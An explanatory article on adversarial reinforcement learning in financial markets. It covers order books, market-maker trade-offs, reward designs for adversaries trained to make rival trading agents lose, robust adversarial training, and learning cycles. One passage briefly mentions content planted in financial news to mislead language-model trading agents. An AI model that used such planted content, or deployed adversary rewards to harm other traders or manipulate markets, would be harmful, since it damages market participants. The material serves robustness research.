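# Adversarial reinforcement learning in markets: agents trained to make rival traders lose

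## Markets, trading agents and the idea of a trained adversary

Adversarial reinforcement learning in markets is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train one program to make a trading program, or trading agent, lose money. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. If the reward rises when a chosen trading agent does worse, the learning program is an *adversary* and the trading agent is its *victim*. Some researchers build adversaries to make trading agents more robust before anyone uses them. Others want to find the agents' weak points or see how such programs affect the markets they trade in.

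Automated agents now also trade for ordinary customers. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports that the retail broker Robinhood opened a trial service in 2026 that lets customers connect agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Most research on trained adversaries concerns much smaller neural networks trained only to trade.

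### The limit order book

A limit order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The highest price any standing buyer offers is the *bid*, and the lowest price any standing seller will accept is the *ask*. The gap between them is the *spread*, and their midpoint is the *mid price*. A *limit order* joins the list and waits. A *market order* trades at once with the offers on the other side, at their stated prices. When several offers share a price, most exchanges fill the oldest first, a rule that *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) calls price-time priority.

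In an example from Gould and colleagues, the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53. Buyers want two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48. A lot is the smallest amount the market trades. Each row below starts from this order book.

| Order that arrives | Bid | Ask | Mid price | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.515 | 0.03 |
| Buy 3 lots at up to $1.51 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 0.02 |
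| Buy 3 lots at up to $1.55 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 0.04 |
| Sell 4 lots at $1.52 or more | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 0.02 |
| Sell 4 lots at $1.47 or more | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.505 | 0.05 |

The seller in the last row gets $1.50 each for two lots, $1.49 for the third and $1.48 for the fourth, an average of about $1.49, and lowers the bid by two cents. The change in price that a trader's own orders cause is called *price impact*. The buyer in the second row moves the mid price by half a cent without trading. Anyone with an account can therefore change the prices that other traders see, and an offer that nobody accepts costs its owner nothing, apart from any fees.

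### The market maker's trade-off

A *market maker* is a trader who continuously quotes a buying and a selling price and earns the difference. With quotes at $1.50 and $1.53, a market maker who buys one unit from one customer and sells it to another earns three cents. A wider gap between the two prices earns more per trade but attracts fewer trades.

*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) uses a standard model of this trade-off, which Avellaneda and Stoikov published in 2008. Orders reach a quote at the rate A·e^(−kδ), where δ is the quote's distance from the mid price, A is the general rate of incoming orders, and k measures how quickly the rate falls with distance. With the model's usual values, A = 140 and k = 1.5, a quote at a distance of 0.2 draws about 104 orders per unit of time and earns about 21. A quote at a distance of 2 draws about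 7 orders and earns about 14. Earnings peak at a distance of 1/k, or about 0.67, where the quote draws about 51 orders and earns about 34.

That calculation leaves out *inventory*, the amount of the asset that the market maker holds. Buyers and sellers do not arrive in pairs, so the maker accumulates stock or ends up owing it. A maker who holds ten units when the price falls five cents loses 50 cents, about as much as seventeen round trips earn at three cents each. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) separate profit from the spread from profit or loss on inventory, and they describe two ways to shed stock. The maker can *hedge*, which means trading at someone else's quote, at a cost. Or the maker can *skew* its quotes, which with too much stock means lowering both its selling and buying prices a little until customers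 have bought the surplus. Both methods reduce the maker's risk but give up some income.

Some customers are also better informed than the maker. *Adverse selection* is the risk of trading with such a customer just before the price moves. Suppose a customer knows that the mid price in the example is about to fall ten cents, from $1.515 to $1.415, and sells to the maker at $1.50. The maker loses 8.5 cents on that unit, but gains only 1.5 cents on a trade with an uninformed customer. With these figures, the maker loses money overall if more than 15% of customers are informed. Wider quotes would cover the loss but drive off the uninformed customers who pay for it.

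An adversary can do the same damage as an informed trader without private information. It sells to the market maker, then pushes the price down with further orders, leaving the market maker with stock that has lost value.

### How a trading agent learns

Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, define the terms for an agent that trades shares. The *state* is the information the agent receives at each step: its cash, its shares, the current price, the best bids and asks, and summary statistics of recent prices. The *action* is to buy, hold or sell a number of shares. The *reward* is the change in the value of the agent's cash and shares from one step to the next. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward.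 An *episode* is one complete run of the simulated market.

A market maker's action is a pair of quotes, and its reward usually includes a penalty for holding inventory. The agent may observe very little. Spooner and Savani's market maker receives only the time and its own inventory. The market makers in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) also receive the price and their own cash, but no information about each other's holdings or quotes.

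A policy learned this way is a set of habits that were rewarded in the training market. If prices usually rose after many buy orders appeared during training, the agent will tend to buy when it sees many buy orders, whoever placed them and for whatever reason. An adversary searches for such habits by trial and error, without needing a theory of why they exist.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

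Game theory has terms for how well a policy performs against an opponent. In a simple example, two market makers, the victim and a rival, compete for 100 investors who each want to buy one share. Investors go to whichever maker offers the better price, as in the dealer market that Ganesh and colleagues simulate. Each maker can sell at two cents above fair value (narrow) or three cents above (wide), and if both quote the same price, they split the investors evenly. The table gives profits in cents, the victim's first.

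| | Rival quotes wide | Rival quotes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim quotes wide** | 150, 150 | 0, 200 |
| **Victim quotes narrow** | 200, 0 | 100, 100 |

A *best response* is a strategy that does best against fixed strategies of the other players. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any policy πᵢ that maximises Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where Uᵢ is player i's expected total reward (later rewards may count for less) and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies. In the table, narrow is the victim's best response to either quote. It earns 200 instead of 150 against a wide rival and 100 instead of 0 against a narrow one. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The rival faces the same choice as the victim, so the only equilibrium here is for both makers to quote narrow.

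If the rival's reward is instead the victim's profit with the sign reversed, the second number in each cell no longer applies and the game becomes *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The rival still quotes narrow, because that limits the victim to 100 cents if it quotes narrow and nothing if it quotes wide. In equilibrium, the victim also quotes narrow and earns 100 cents. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much less than this it earns against a best-responding rival. Exploitability is 100 cents for a victim that always quotes wide, 50 for one that tosses a coin to choose its quote, and zero for one that always quotes narrow. Spooner and Savani base their argument for adversarial training on the fact that no opponent in a zero-sum game can exploit an equilibrium strategy.

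The original table also shows how an agent can learn to be exploitable. Two makers that both quote wide earn 150 each, more than at equilibrium, and an agent trained beside an accommodating rival may settle there. A different rival can then undercut it and take everything. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) makes the general point that policies trained in settings where players can gain together are easier to exploit, because they may have learned to cooperate.

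### Why harm and profit come apart

Real markets are not zero-sum between two traders, because other people trade in them too. In the table, the investors pay a total of 300 cents above fair value when both makers quote wide and 200 cents when both quote narrow, so the makers' combined profit depends on how much they take from the investors.

Now the rival can also sell at one cent below fair value. If it does, all 100 investors buy from it, so it loses 100 cents to them and the victim earns nothing with either quote. This is the worst option for a rival rewarded for profit, but it is the best reply to a narrow quote for a rival whose reward is the victim's loss.

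Lauffer and colleagues call it *self-sabotage* when an agent acts against its own interest in the underlying game because its training objective rewards it for doing so. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where minimising the other player's reward is the same as maximising one's own. In other games it can defeat the purpose of the training, because a victim with no good reply has nothing to learn. They therefore allow only adversary policies that would be a best response to at least one policy the other player might adopt. This rules out the below-cost quote, because nothing the victim could do would make it the rival's most profitable choice.

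However, Lauffer and colleagues were mainly thinking of cooperative games, and the test may exclude too much in a market. Ataiefard and Hemmati point out that an adversary can trade legally while covertly manipulating the market against a particular competitor. A firm that gains elsewhere from that competitor's failure might well pay for such an attack, up to a point. To keep their attack realistic, Ataiefard and Hemmati give the adversary a fixed budget and include its own money in its reward.

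The adversary and the victim can also both lose. Suppose the adversary buys ten units at an average of $1.55 to start a rise, the victim follows and buys ten at $1.58, and the mid price then drifts back to $1.515. The adversary has lost 35 cents and the victim 65 cents, and whoever sold to them has gained the combined dollar. A researcher who measured only the victim's losses would count this as a successful attack. An outside attacker would often be unable to measure even those losses, because the victim's reward is often private in open systems with many parties, as Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

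### Four things called adversarial

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for arrangements that differ in what the attacker controls and what it stands to lose.

An *environment adversary* sets market conditions within fixed limits but does not trade. In Spooner and Savani's model, it controls the drift of the price (its steady tendency to rise or fall), the rate at which orders arrive, and how quickly that rate falls with distance from the mid price. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) also lets the adversary control how strongly one trade sets off others and how far each trade moves the price. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes a variant by Gašperov and Kostanjčar in which the adversary displaces the market maker's quotes. Spooner and Savani present their adversary as a proxy for other traders who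 want to profit at the market maker's expense. The proxy is loose because the adversary has no money to lose and is restrained only by the limits.

A *trading adversary* can affect the victim only by placing its own orders or prices in the same market, and it bears the cost of every trade it makes. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses trading to illustrate this restriction on an attacker's actions. The attacker can send orders that will appear in the victim's data feed, but cannot alter a third party's orders. Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary and a hostile market maker in Wang and colleagues' simulated market both work under this restriction.

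In an *observation attack*, by contrast, the attacker alters the data the victim receives. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) considers an attacker who makes imperceptibly small changes to the market data sent to a trading program. *Fake News, Real Crashes* studies content planted in the financial information that language-model agents read. The attacker needs access to the data or the news but does not have to place any orders.

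A *profit-seeking exploiter* is a learning agent that pursues its own profit and learns to earn it by inducing or using other traders' mistakes. It is not an adversary in the strict sense, because its reward does not include anyone else's losses. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) observes that such a learner does not distinguish economically desirable profit from profit that may undermine the market's integrity. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) studies one such learner, which has no built-in rule for manipulation, among retail traders who follow the herd.

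Researchers have drawn four conclusions from work on these agents. Spooner and Savani argue that training against an adversary makes a trading agent safer. Gleave and colleagues' work supports the view that trained adversaries mainly reveal how exploitable learned policies are, even policies that do well against ordinary opponents. A third view is that learning agents that exploit other traders make the market less stable. A fourth, more favourable view comes from Wang and colleagues' work: a hostile competitor can improve a market by narrowing the spreads its customers pay.

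These views differ mainly on whether a defence against one adversary also works against the next, and whether an attack that succeeds in a simulator would work and be profitable in a real market.

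## How an adversary is trained against a trading agent

Researchers first fix the victim's policy. They then decide what the adversary can do and observe, define its reward, and let it learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Those who want a more robust victim then retrain it against the adversary, often many times.

### Freezing the victim

When two agents learn at the same time, each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. To avoid this, Ataiefard and Hemmati train the victim first, in ABIDES, a program that simulates a stock exchange and its traders. They save the best version, return it to the market as a trader that no longer learns, and then start training the adversary.

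A fixed victim reduces the two-player game to a single-player one, as Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the market moves from state s to state s′ when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b. If the victim chooses b with a fixed probability π(b | s), the adversary faces a market with the rule

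P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

Freezing the victim's policy removes its action from the left-hand side of the equation. Its habit of buying after a run of buy orders becomes a fixed feature of the market, which any standard learning algorithm can discover. In a market with many traders, the same step requires freezing every trader except the attackers, as Peng and colleagues do.

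The adversary needs many attempts to learn. Casper and colleagues trained theirs for 50 million steps in a simulated football game. Ataiefard and Hemmati used four days of market data. Their agents can act every 20 milliseconds from 9:30 to 16:00, so they can make up to 4.7 million decisions in four days. In a simulator, failed attempts use only computing time and the victim never adapts to them, but each one would cost a real attacker money.

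### What the adversary controls and sees

*Control* means the actions the adversary can take. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) lists methods researchers have tried, mostly outside finance: applying outside forces to the agent, changing the rules of its environment, disturbing its actions, and attacking its observations. In a market, environment adversaries and observation attacks use these kinds of methods, while a trading adversary can act only through its own orders.

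*Access* is the information an adversary has about its victim, and *white-box* access includes the victim's internal workings. Casper and colleagues gave some adversaries the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of its own future reward as additional observations. Others received the activity inside the victim's neural network, and some received all of this. In the football game, adversaries that received the network's activity performed as well after 5 million steps as a black-box adversary did after 50 million.

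With *black-box* access, the adversary learns only from the victim's behaviour, but researchers use the label loosely. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attacker that has no knowledge of the victim's network but receives everything the victim observes. For a trading agent, that would include its cash and inventory, which competitors do not normally know.

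*Gray-box* access lies between the two. Ataiefard and Hemmati assume the attacker does not know the victim's code, network or training method, but sees the state of the market and the victim's actions. They consider this realistic because many trading platforms publish such decisions.

An adversary can be trained with a reward based on information it doesn't observe. Wang and colleagues trained a hostile market maker that observes nothing about its victim, but its reward depends on the victim's profit and inventory, which the researchers can look up in the simulator.

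### Three ways to write the reward

In the formulas below, r_v is the victim's reward and r_a is the adversary's profit. G is the adversary's gain in wealth, and D is how much the victim's action probabilities change.

| Reward | Formula | What the trainer must know about the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Pure harm | R = −r_v | Its reward |
| Weighted mix | R = w·r_a − (1 − w)·r_v | Its reward |
| Own profit plus disturbance | R = α·G + D | Its action probabilities |

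Wang and colleagues give their hostile market maker the pure-harm reward. The victim's reward is its profit minus a penalty proportional to the square of its inventory and an extra penalty for inventory left at the end. The adversary can therefore increase its own reward by reducing the victim's profit or by leaving the victim with unwanted inventory.

They use the weighted mix for a hybrid agent, which also chooses its own weight w at every step. Without a further rule, the agent would usually choose an extreme. Its reward changes with w at the rate r_a + r_v, so it would do best with w = 1 whenever the two makers' rewards add up to more than zero, and with w = 0 whenever they add up to less. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, c·(w − 0.5)². For given rewards, the best weight is then

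w = 0.5 + (r_a + r_v) / 2c,

within the limits of 0 and 1. It rises above one half whenever the makers jointly do well, however they divide the gains. A learned weight above one half is thus weak evidence that the agent has found self-interest to be the better strategy.

The third reward comes from Ataiefard and Hemmati. The scaling factor α keeps the adversary from concentrating on its own profit. D is the difference between the probability of the action the victim would have taken and the probability of the action it takes after the adversary's order. If the victim would have bought with probability 0.8 but buys with probability 0.5 after the order, D is 0.3.

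Read literally, this formula adds nothing to D when a victim switches from buying with probability 0.8 to selling with probability 0.8, even though its decision has reversed. D also counts changes that help the victim. Ataiefard and Hemmati write that the reward takes the victim's losses into account, but the printed formula has no term for them. D is also hard to reconcile with gray-box access, because someone who sees only the victim's trades does not know the probabilities behind them.

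### An illustration: the price of harm

The following example uses simplified numbers. Two market makers split incoming orders in proportion to e^(−1.5d), where d is the distance of a maker's quote from the mid price. Each maker's average profit per incoming order is its share times d. The victim always quotes at d = 2.5. The last column shows how much profit the rival gives up for each extra unit of harm to the victim, compared with the row above.

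| Rival's quote (d) | Rival's profit | Victim's profit | Cost of one more unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | |
| 2.0 | 1.36 | 0.80 | None: the rival gains |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 7.8 |

A rival interested only in profit would quote at about 2.0. This costs the victim 0.45 per order as a side effect, because the rival's better price wins customers. Going down to 1.5 costs the rival 0.13 and the victim another 0.35. Further harm quickly becomes more expensive for the rival. Quoting at the mid price takes 0.40 of the 0.46 that the victim still earns, but the rival gives up all its profit.

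The reward determines how low the rival sets its quote. With the weighted mix, it accepts a cost of up to (1 − w)/w for each unit of harm. Its best quote is about 1.73 at w = 0.7, 1.44 at w = 0.5, and 0.69 at w = 0.2. If the reward counts only harm, the rival lowers its quote to zero because its own losses do not count.

To measure the effect of the hostile reward, a researcher has to compare the adversary with an ordinary profit-seeking competitor. In this example, the victim's profit falls by 0.79 when the rival moves from 2.5 to 1.5, but more than half of that fall would have happened with an ordinary competitor quoting at 2.0.

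Wang and colleagues use the same kind of sharing rule in their simulator. Their victim quotes near 2.5, but the hostile maker stops near 1.5, even though it is rewarded only for harming the victim. One possible reason is that the victim's reward includes an inventory penalty, so a victim with fewer orders earns less but also carries less risk. Another is that the hostile maker has little left to gain below 1.5, so its training may have slowed there.

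### Learning by policy gradient

Most of these adversaries learn by *policy gradient*, a method that makes successful actions more likely. The policy gives a probability to each possible action. The adversary tries actions, and a second network, the *critic*, predicts how much reward should follow. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is the *advantage*, A. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction

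A · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s),

which raises the probability of action a in state s if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative.

In the quoting example, suppose the adversary usually quotes at 2.0 and happens to try 1.5. With the pure-harm reward, the critic predicts −0.80 but the reward is −0.46, so the advantage is +0.34 and 1.5 becomes more likely. If the adversary is instead rewarded for its own profit, the critic predicts 1.36 but the reward is 1.23, so the advantage is −0.13 and 1.5 becomes less likely. Neither calculation requires access to the victim's network.

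Market outcomes are noisy, and a single lucky trade can point the policy in the wrong direction. Ataiefard and Hemmati use a method called A2C, which runs several copies of the policy on different data and averages their adjustments. Wang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

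min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where *clip* keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier before it has collected new experience.

### Training both sides

An adversary trained this far can expose a weakness, but the victim has learned nothing. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, trains both. They worked with simulated robots, and their adversary pushed on the robots' bodies to make them fall. Its reward is the victim's with the sign reversed, so the aim is to find

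max_μ min_ν E[Σ_t r_t],

where μ is the victim's policy, ν is the adversary's, and r_t is the victim's reward at time t. The algorithm works in rounds. It trains the victim for a number of updates with the adversary frozen, then the adversary with the victim frozen, and repeats. A permanently fixed adversary would not do, because the victim could learn to withstand its particular pushes and nothing else.

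The method seemed promising for markets because Pinto and colleagues had designed it to handle differences between simulation and reality. They treat an error in the simulator, such as the wrong friction, as an extra force on the robot. An agent that withstands the worst such forces should cope with a world that differs from its simulator. Their robots did perform better than ordinary ones when the researchers changed mass and friction. The gains were uneven when conditions stayed the same. The best adversarially trained two-legged walker scored 5,854 against 5,418 for the best ordinary one, but the adversarially trained one-legged hopper scored 3,590 against 3,614. Spooner and Savani later applied the idea to market making.

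The researcher has to decide how strong the adversary may be. If it has no strength, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that too much strength makes learning unstable and, in the extreme case, the victim can never succeed. Wang and colleagues' environment adversary can set the arrival rate of orders between 300 and 500 (normally 400) and volatility between 0.2 and 2.0 (normally 1.1). *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* criticises earlier methods for assuming that someone has already chosen such limits well.

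The quoting example shows what can go wrong if the limits are too loose. Against a pure-harm rival that gives its services away at d = 0, the victim's best quote is about 0.85, which earns 0.19. If the victim uses that quote against an ordinary rival at 2.0, it earns 0.72, about 30% less than the 1.04 it would earn with the best reply.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which an aggressive adversary keeps pushing the learner into states it cannot recover from, so the learner sees too little good behaviour to improve. Wu and colleagues change the adversary's reward to −(r_v + R(s)), where R(s) is higher the closer the learner is to failure, so the adversary has less reason to attack a learner that is already failing. In a simulated running task, this worked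 better than an adversary that ignored the danger and much better than one that attacked harder when the learner was in trouble. A trading version might attack less when a market maker approaches its inventory limit, though Wu and colleagues tested only physical control tasks.

Giving an adversary better access to its victim seems to help less with hardening the victim than with attacking it. Casper and colleagues at first reported that victims trained against white-box adversaries were the most robust on average. A later version of the study, *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), found no clear improvement over training against black-box adversaries in its simulated running task.

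### Why the two sides may never settle

Alternating training does not always end in an equilibrium. Suppose a market maker can favour holding stock or owing it, and an adversary can push the price up or down. Holding stock earns 1 if the price rises and loses 1 if it falls, and owing stock does the reverse. If the market maker tends to hold stock, the adversary learns to push the price down. The market maker then learns to owe stock, the adversary learns to push the price up, and the market maker goes back to holding. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random with equal probability, but each keeps moving past that point because it gains by responding to the other's current tendency.

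This game is Matching Pennies, and the cycle occurs under many learning algorithms. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learners that favour whatever has worked best so far while keeping some variety in their choices. It proves that in zero-sum games like this one, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. One part of the proof shows that a set of possible starting points keeps its volume as learning proceeds, so the paths cannot all shrink towards the equilibrium. The other part finds a quantity that stays constant along each path, which keeps the learners circling.

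The two agents' strategies circle the equilibrium, and only their average over time approaches it. Training could have stopped anywhere on the circle, so the latest version of the trading agent may be no safer than an earlier one. A researcher hardening the agent would come closer to the average by choosing at random among versions saved throughout the run.

The proof assumes that learning is smooth and continuous in time, and that players choose directly among a few strategies. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result to a class of games in which players instead adjust parameters that determine their strategies through nonlinear functions, as in a neural network. Its example is a game of rock-paper-scissors played through such parameters.

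Some games do settle. In the quoting example, a pure-harm rival always prefers d = 0, and the victim always answers with 0.85. Cycling occurs only in games where each side gains by being unpredictable, such as those where the adversary controls the direction of the price.

Training can also break down without cycling. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested Pinto and colleagues' method on a very simple system, which could stand for a market maker's excess inventory. In one of their examples, the victim's policy shrinks the excess to 63% of its size at each step. The adversary's policy, with strength L, adds 0.15L to that fraction, so the excess grows at every step once L exceeds about 2.5. The adversary's training raised L from 0 to beyond that point while the victim's policy was frozen.

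Zhang and colleagues' solution is to start with a victim that can already withstand the worst attack, then update it one small step at a time, training the adversary fully after each step. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium in their simple system. The proof does not cover neural networks in a market, where no one can easily check whether the initial victim can withstand the worst attack.

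Wang and colleagues avoid alternating training by first training an environment adversary against a market maker that follows a fixed rule, then training their own market maker in the conditions the adversary creates. This process cannot cycle, but the adversary has learned the weaknesses of the rule-based market maker, not those of the agent it is meant to make more robust.

### Attackers on the sidelines and rewards written by language models

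Two methods from 2025 change the recipe. Their inventors tested neither in a market.

In October, Peng and colleagues proposed an attacker that takes no part in the victim's task. For example, a neutral car on a motorway can make a nearby car fail by the way it drives. Such an attacker often cannot see the victim's reward, so its own reward has to be based on visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task. Another network estimates this reward from what the attacker can see. The attacks cut the victims' success rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the video game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving tasks.

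In a market, delaying the victim might mean keeping it from completing a large order, and damaging it might mean causing it to sell at a poor price. An order book suits a third-party attacker because all participants respond to the same list of offers. However, the attacker would have to recognise which orders belong to the victim, which is difficult where trading is anonymous.

Jiang and colleagues' method, published in July, uses large language models to write the reward. One model receives a description of the task and proposes several reward formulas. The researchers briefly train an adversary with each, and a second model compares the results and picks the best formula. The first model then writes improved versions, using that formula and the record of the adversary's training with it. In a simulated sumo match, the models added rewards for unbalancing the opponent and penalties for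 leaning over. Earlier attackers had learned only from winning or losing.

The method also identifies *critical states*, when a random action would hurt the victim most. In these states, the adversary earns extra reward for changing the victim's action a lot while changing its observations only a little. For a market maker, a critical state might be holding too much stock with only a few minutes left in the day to sell it.

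A language model could easily suggest reward formulas for the adversary, such as one that rewards increasing the victim's inventory, but choosing between them still requires a measure of how badly the victim did. A large inventory, for example, is harmful only if the price then moves against the victim's position.

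## The case that training against an adversary makes a trading agent safer

A trading agent trained only in calm markets has had no chance to learn what to do in bad ones. Supporters of adversarial training argue that an agent exposed to the worst conditions in training is less likely to lose heavily when similar conditions occur after deployment.

Suppose real market conditions stay within certain limits, and an adversary can choose any conditions inside them. If the agent earns at least V under the worst conditions the adversary can choose, it earns at least V in every market within the limits. Training on randomly chosen conditions doesn't guarantee a minimum, because an agent can do well on average and still lose heavily in a rare market. Spooner and Savani applied this argument to market making in 2020 and expected it to make learning agents considerably more practical to use in real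 markets.

The minimum performance a trading agent can be guaranteed depends on the limits placed on its opponent. *Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book* (2026) considers a market maker that must post its quotes before it learns the market price or what the next customer is willing to pay. If an opponent can choose both without restriction, no learning method can guarantee that the maker's average shortfall against a benchmark chosen with hindsight will shrink towards zero, even if the maker learns everything about each round once it is over.

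### The market in the original experiment

In Spooner and Savani's model, the price starts at 100 and moves in 200 steps, each of length Δt = 0.005:

Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + b·Δt + σWₙ.

Here b is the drift, σ is the volatility (always 2), and Wₙ is a random shock with variance Δt. At each step, the market maker offers to buy one unit at δ⁺ below the price and to sell one at δ⁻ above it. Orders reach each quote at rate A·e^(−kδ). The maker's wealth is its cash plus the market value of its inventory. The inventory can range from 50 units owed to 50 units held.

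Spooner and Savani trained market makers in three settings:

| Setting | Drift b | Order rate A | Decay k | When the values change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 140 | 1.5 | Never |
| Random | −5 to 5 | 105 to 175 | 1.125 to 1.875 | At random, before each episode |
| Strategic | −5 to 5 | 105 to 175 | 1.125 to 1.875 | At every step, as the adversary chooses |

A and k can vary by up to 25% either side of their usual values. The strategic adversary learns alongside the market maker, and its reward is the negative of the maker's. It observes the time and the maker's inventory. It controls all three values in some versions and only one in others. Each market maker trained for a million episodes, then traded for 100,000 test episodes in the fixed market.

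### The best quotes in a single step

A simpler game with only one step shows what a market maker should learn. If the step is the unit of time, b is the price change over the step and λ⁺ and λ⁻ are the expected numbers of purchases and sales. Each purchase earns the discount δ⁺ and then gains b when the price moves. Each sale earns δ⁻ and misses out on b. The existing inventory H gains b per unit. The expected gain is therefore

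f = λ⁺(δ⁺ + b) + λ⁻(δ⁻ − b) + bH.

Since λ⁺ = A·e^(−kδ⁺) and λ⁻ = A·e^(−kδ⁻), the gain changes with each quote as follows:

∂f/∂δ⁺ = λ⁺[1 − k(δ⁺ + b)]

∂f/∂δ⁻ = λ⁻[1 − k(δ⁻ − b)]

Setting both to zero gives the best quotes:

δ⁺ = 1/k − b and δ⁻ = 1/k + b.

Without drift, the maker should place both quotes 1/k from the price, or 0.67 away when k = 1.5. If the price is about to fall by 0.1, it should bid 0.77 below the price and ask 0.57 above it. It then expects to sell about 35% more than it buys, which reduces its stock before the fall.

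Spooner and Savani's printed equations have the opposite signs on b, which would make the maker buy more eagerly just before a fall. Their payoff formula is the same as the one above, so it gives the signs derived here. Yang and Xu also obtain these signs in a model where the maker's own trades move the price against it by ξ. The best quotes there are 1/k − b + ξ and 1/k + b + ξ, so the maker widens both by ξ. The misprint does not affect Spooner and Savani's experiments, because their agents learned from simulated trading and never used the misprinted equations.

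### Which drift the adversary should choose

The maker's gain changes with b at the rate λ⁺ − λ⁻ + H, which is the inventory the maker expects to hold after trading. The adversary should therefore push the price down when the maker expects to hold stock, and up when it expects to be short.

Spooner and Savani claim that the equilibrium drift is at its limit when inventory is nonzero, and that every drift is an equilibrium when inventory is zero. The second claim is wrong. If a maker with no inventory expects a drift of −0.1, it will quote 0.77 and 0.57 and end up owing stock on average. The adversary would then do better to raise the price. The same reasoning rules out every other nonzero drift. They also state that all drifts give the maker the same payoff, but a maker that correctly anticipates a drift of 0.1 in either direction earns about 1% more than it would with no drift.

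The first claim can fail when inventory is small. Suppose the drift limit is 0.1 and the step is long enough for A to equal 140. A maker expecting the price to fall by 0.1 buys about 44 units and sells about 60. If it started with more than about 15.5 units, it still holds stock on average, and the adversary should push the price down as far as it can. A maker that started with 10 units would sell more than it has on average, so the equilibrium drift is only about −0.065, at which the maker's average net sales are exactly 10 units.

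In the simulation, however, the steps are so short that A is only 0.7 orders per step, or 0.875 at its upper limit. The expected trading in one step is too small to reverse a holding of even one unit, so the adversary should use the full drift whenever inventory is not zero. The adversary that controlled only the drift learned this all-or-nothing policy.

### What the market makers learned

The table gives results in the fixed market. The figures after ± and in the inventory column are standard deviations. A "penalty" subtracts a multiple of the maker's squared inventory from its reward at every step.

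| Training | Final wealth | Sharpe ratio | Final inventory | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 | 1.42 |
| Random | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 | 1.36 |
| Adversary controls A | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 | 1.46 |
| Adversary controls k | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 | 1.45 |
| Adversary controls drift | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 | 1.43 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
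| Fixed, penalty 0.001 | 66.1 ± 7.4 | 8.94 | 2.97 | 1.44 |
| Fixed, penalty 0.01 | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 | 1.60 |

Training against the full adversary reduced the market maker's average final wealth by about 3% and the standard deviation of that wealth by almost half. This raised its Sharpe ratio, defined here as average final wealth divided by its standard deviation. Customers paid only slightly more, as the average spread rose from 1.42 to 1.44.

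There was little risk left to remove. A maker with a spread of 1.44 earns about 0.72 on each of roughly 90 trades in an episode, so chance variation in the number of trades alone gives its profit a standard deviation of between 6 and 7. The fixed-trained maker's standard deviation of 12.0 came mostly from price changes while it held or owed stock.

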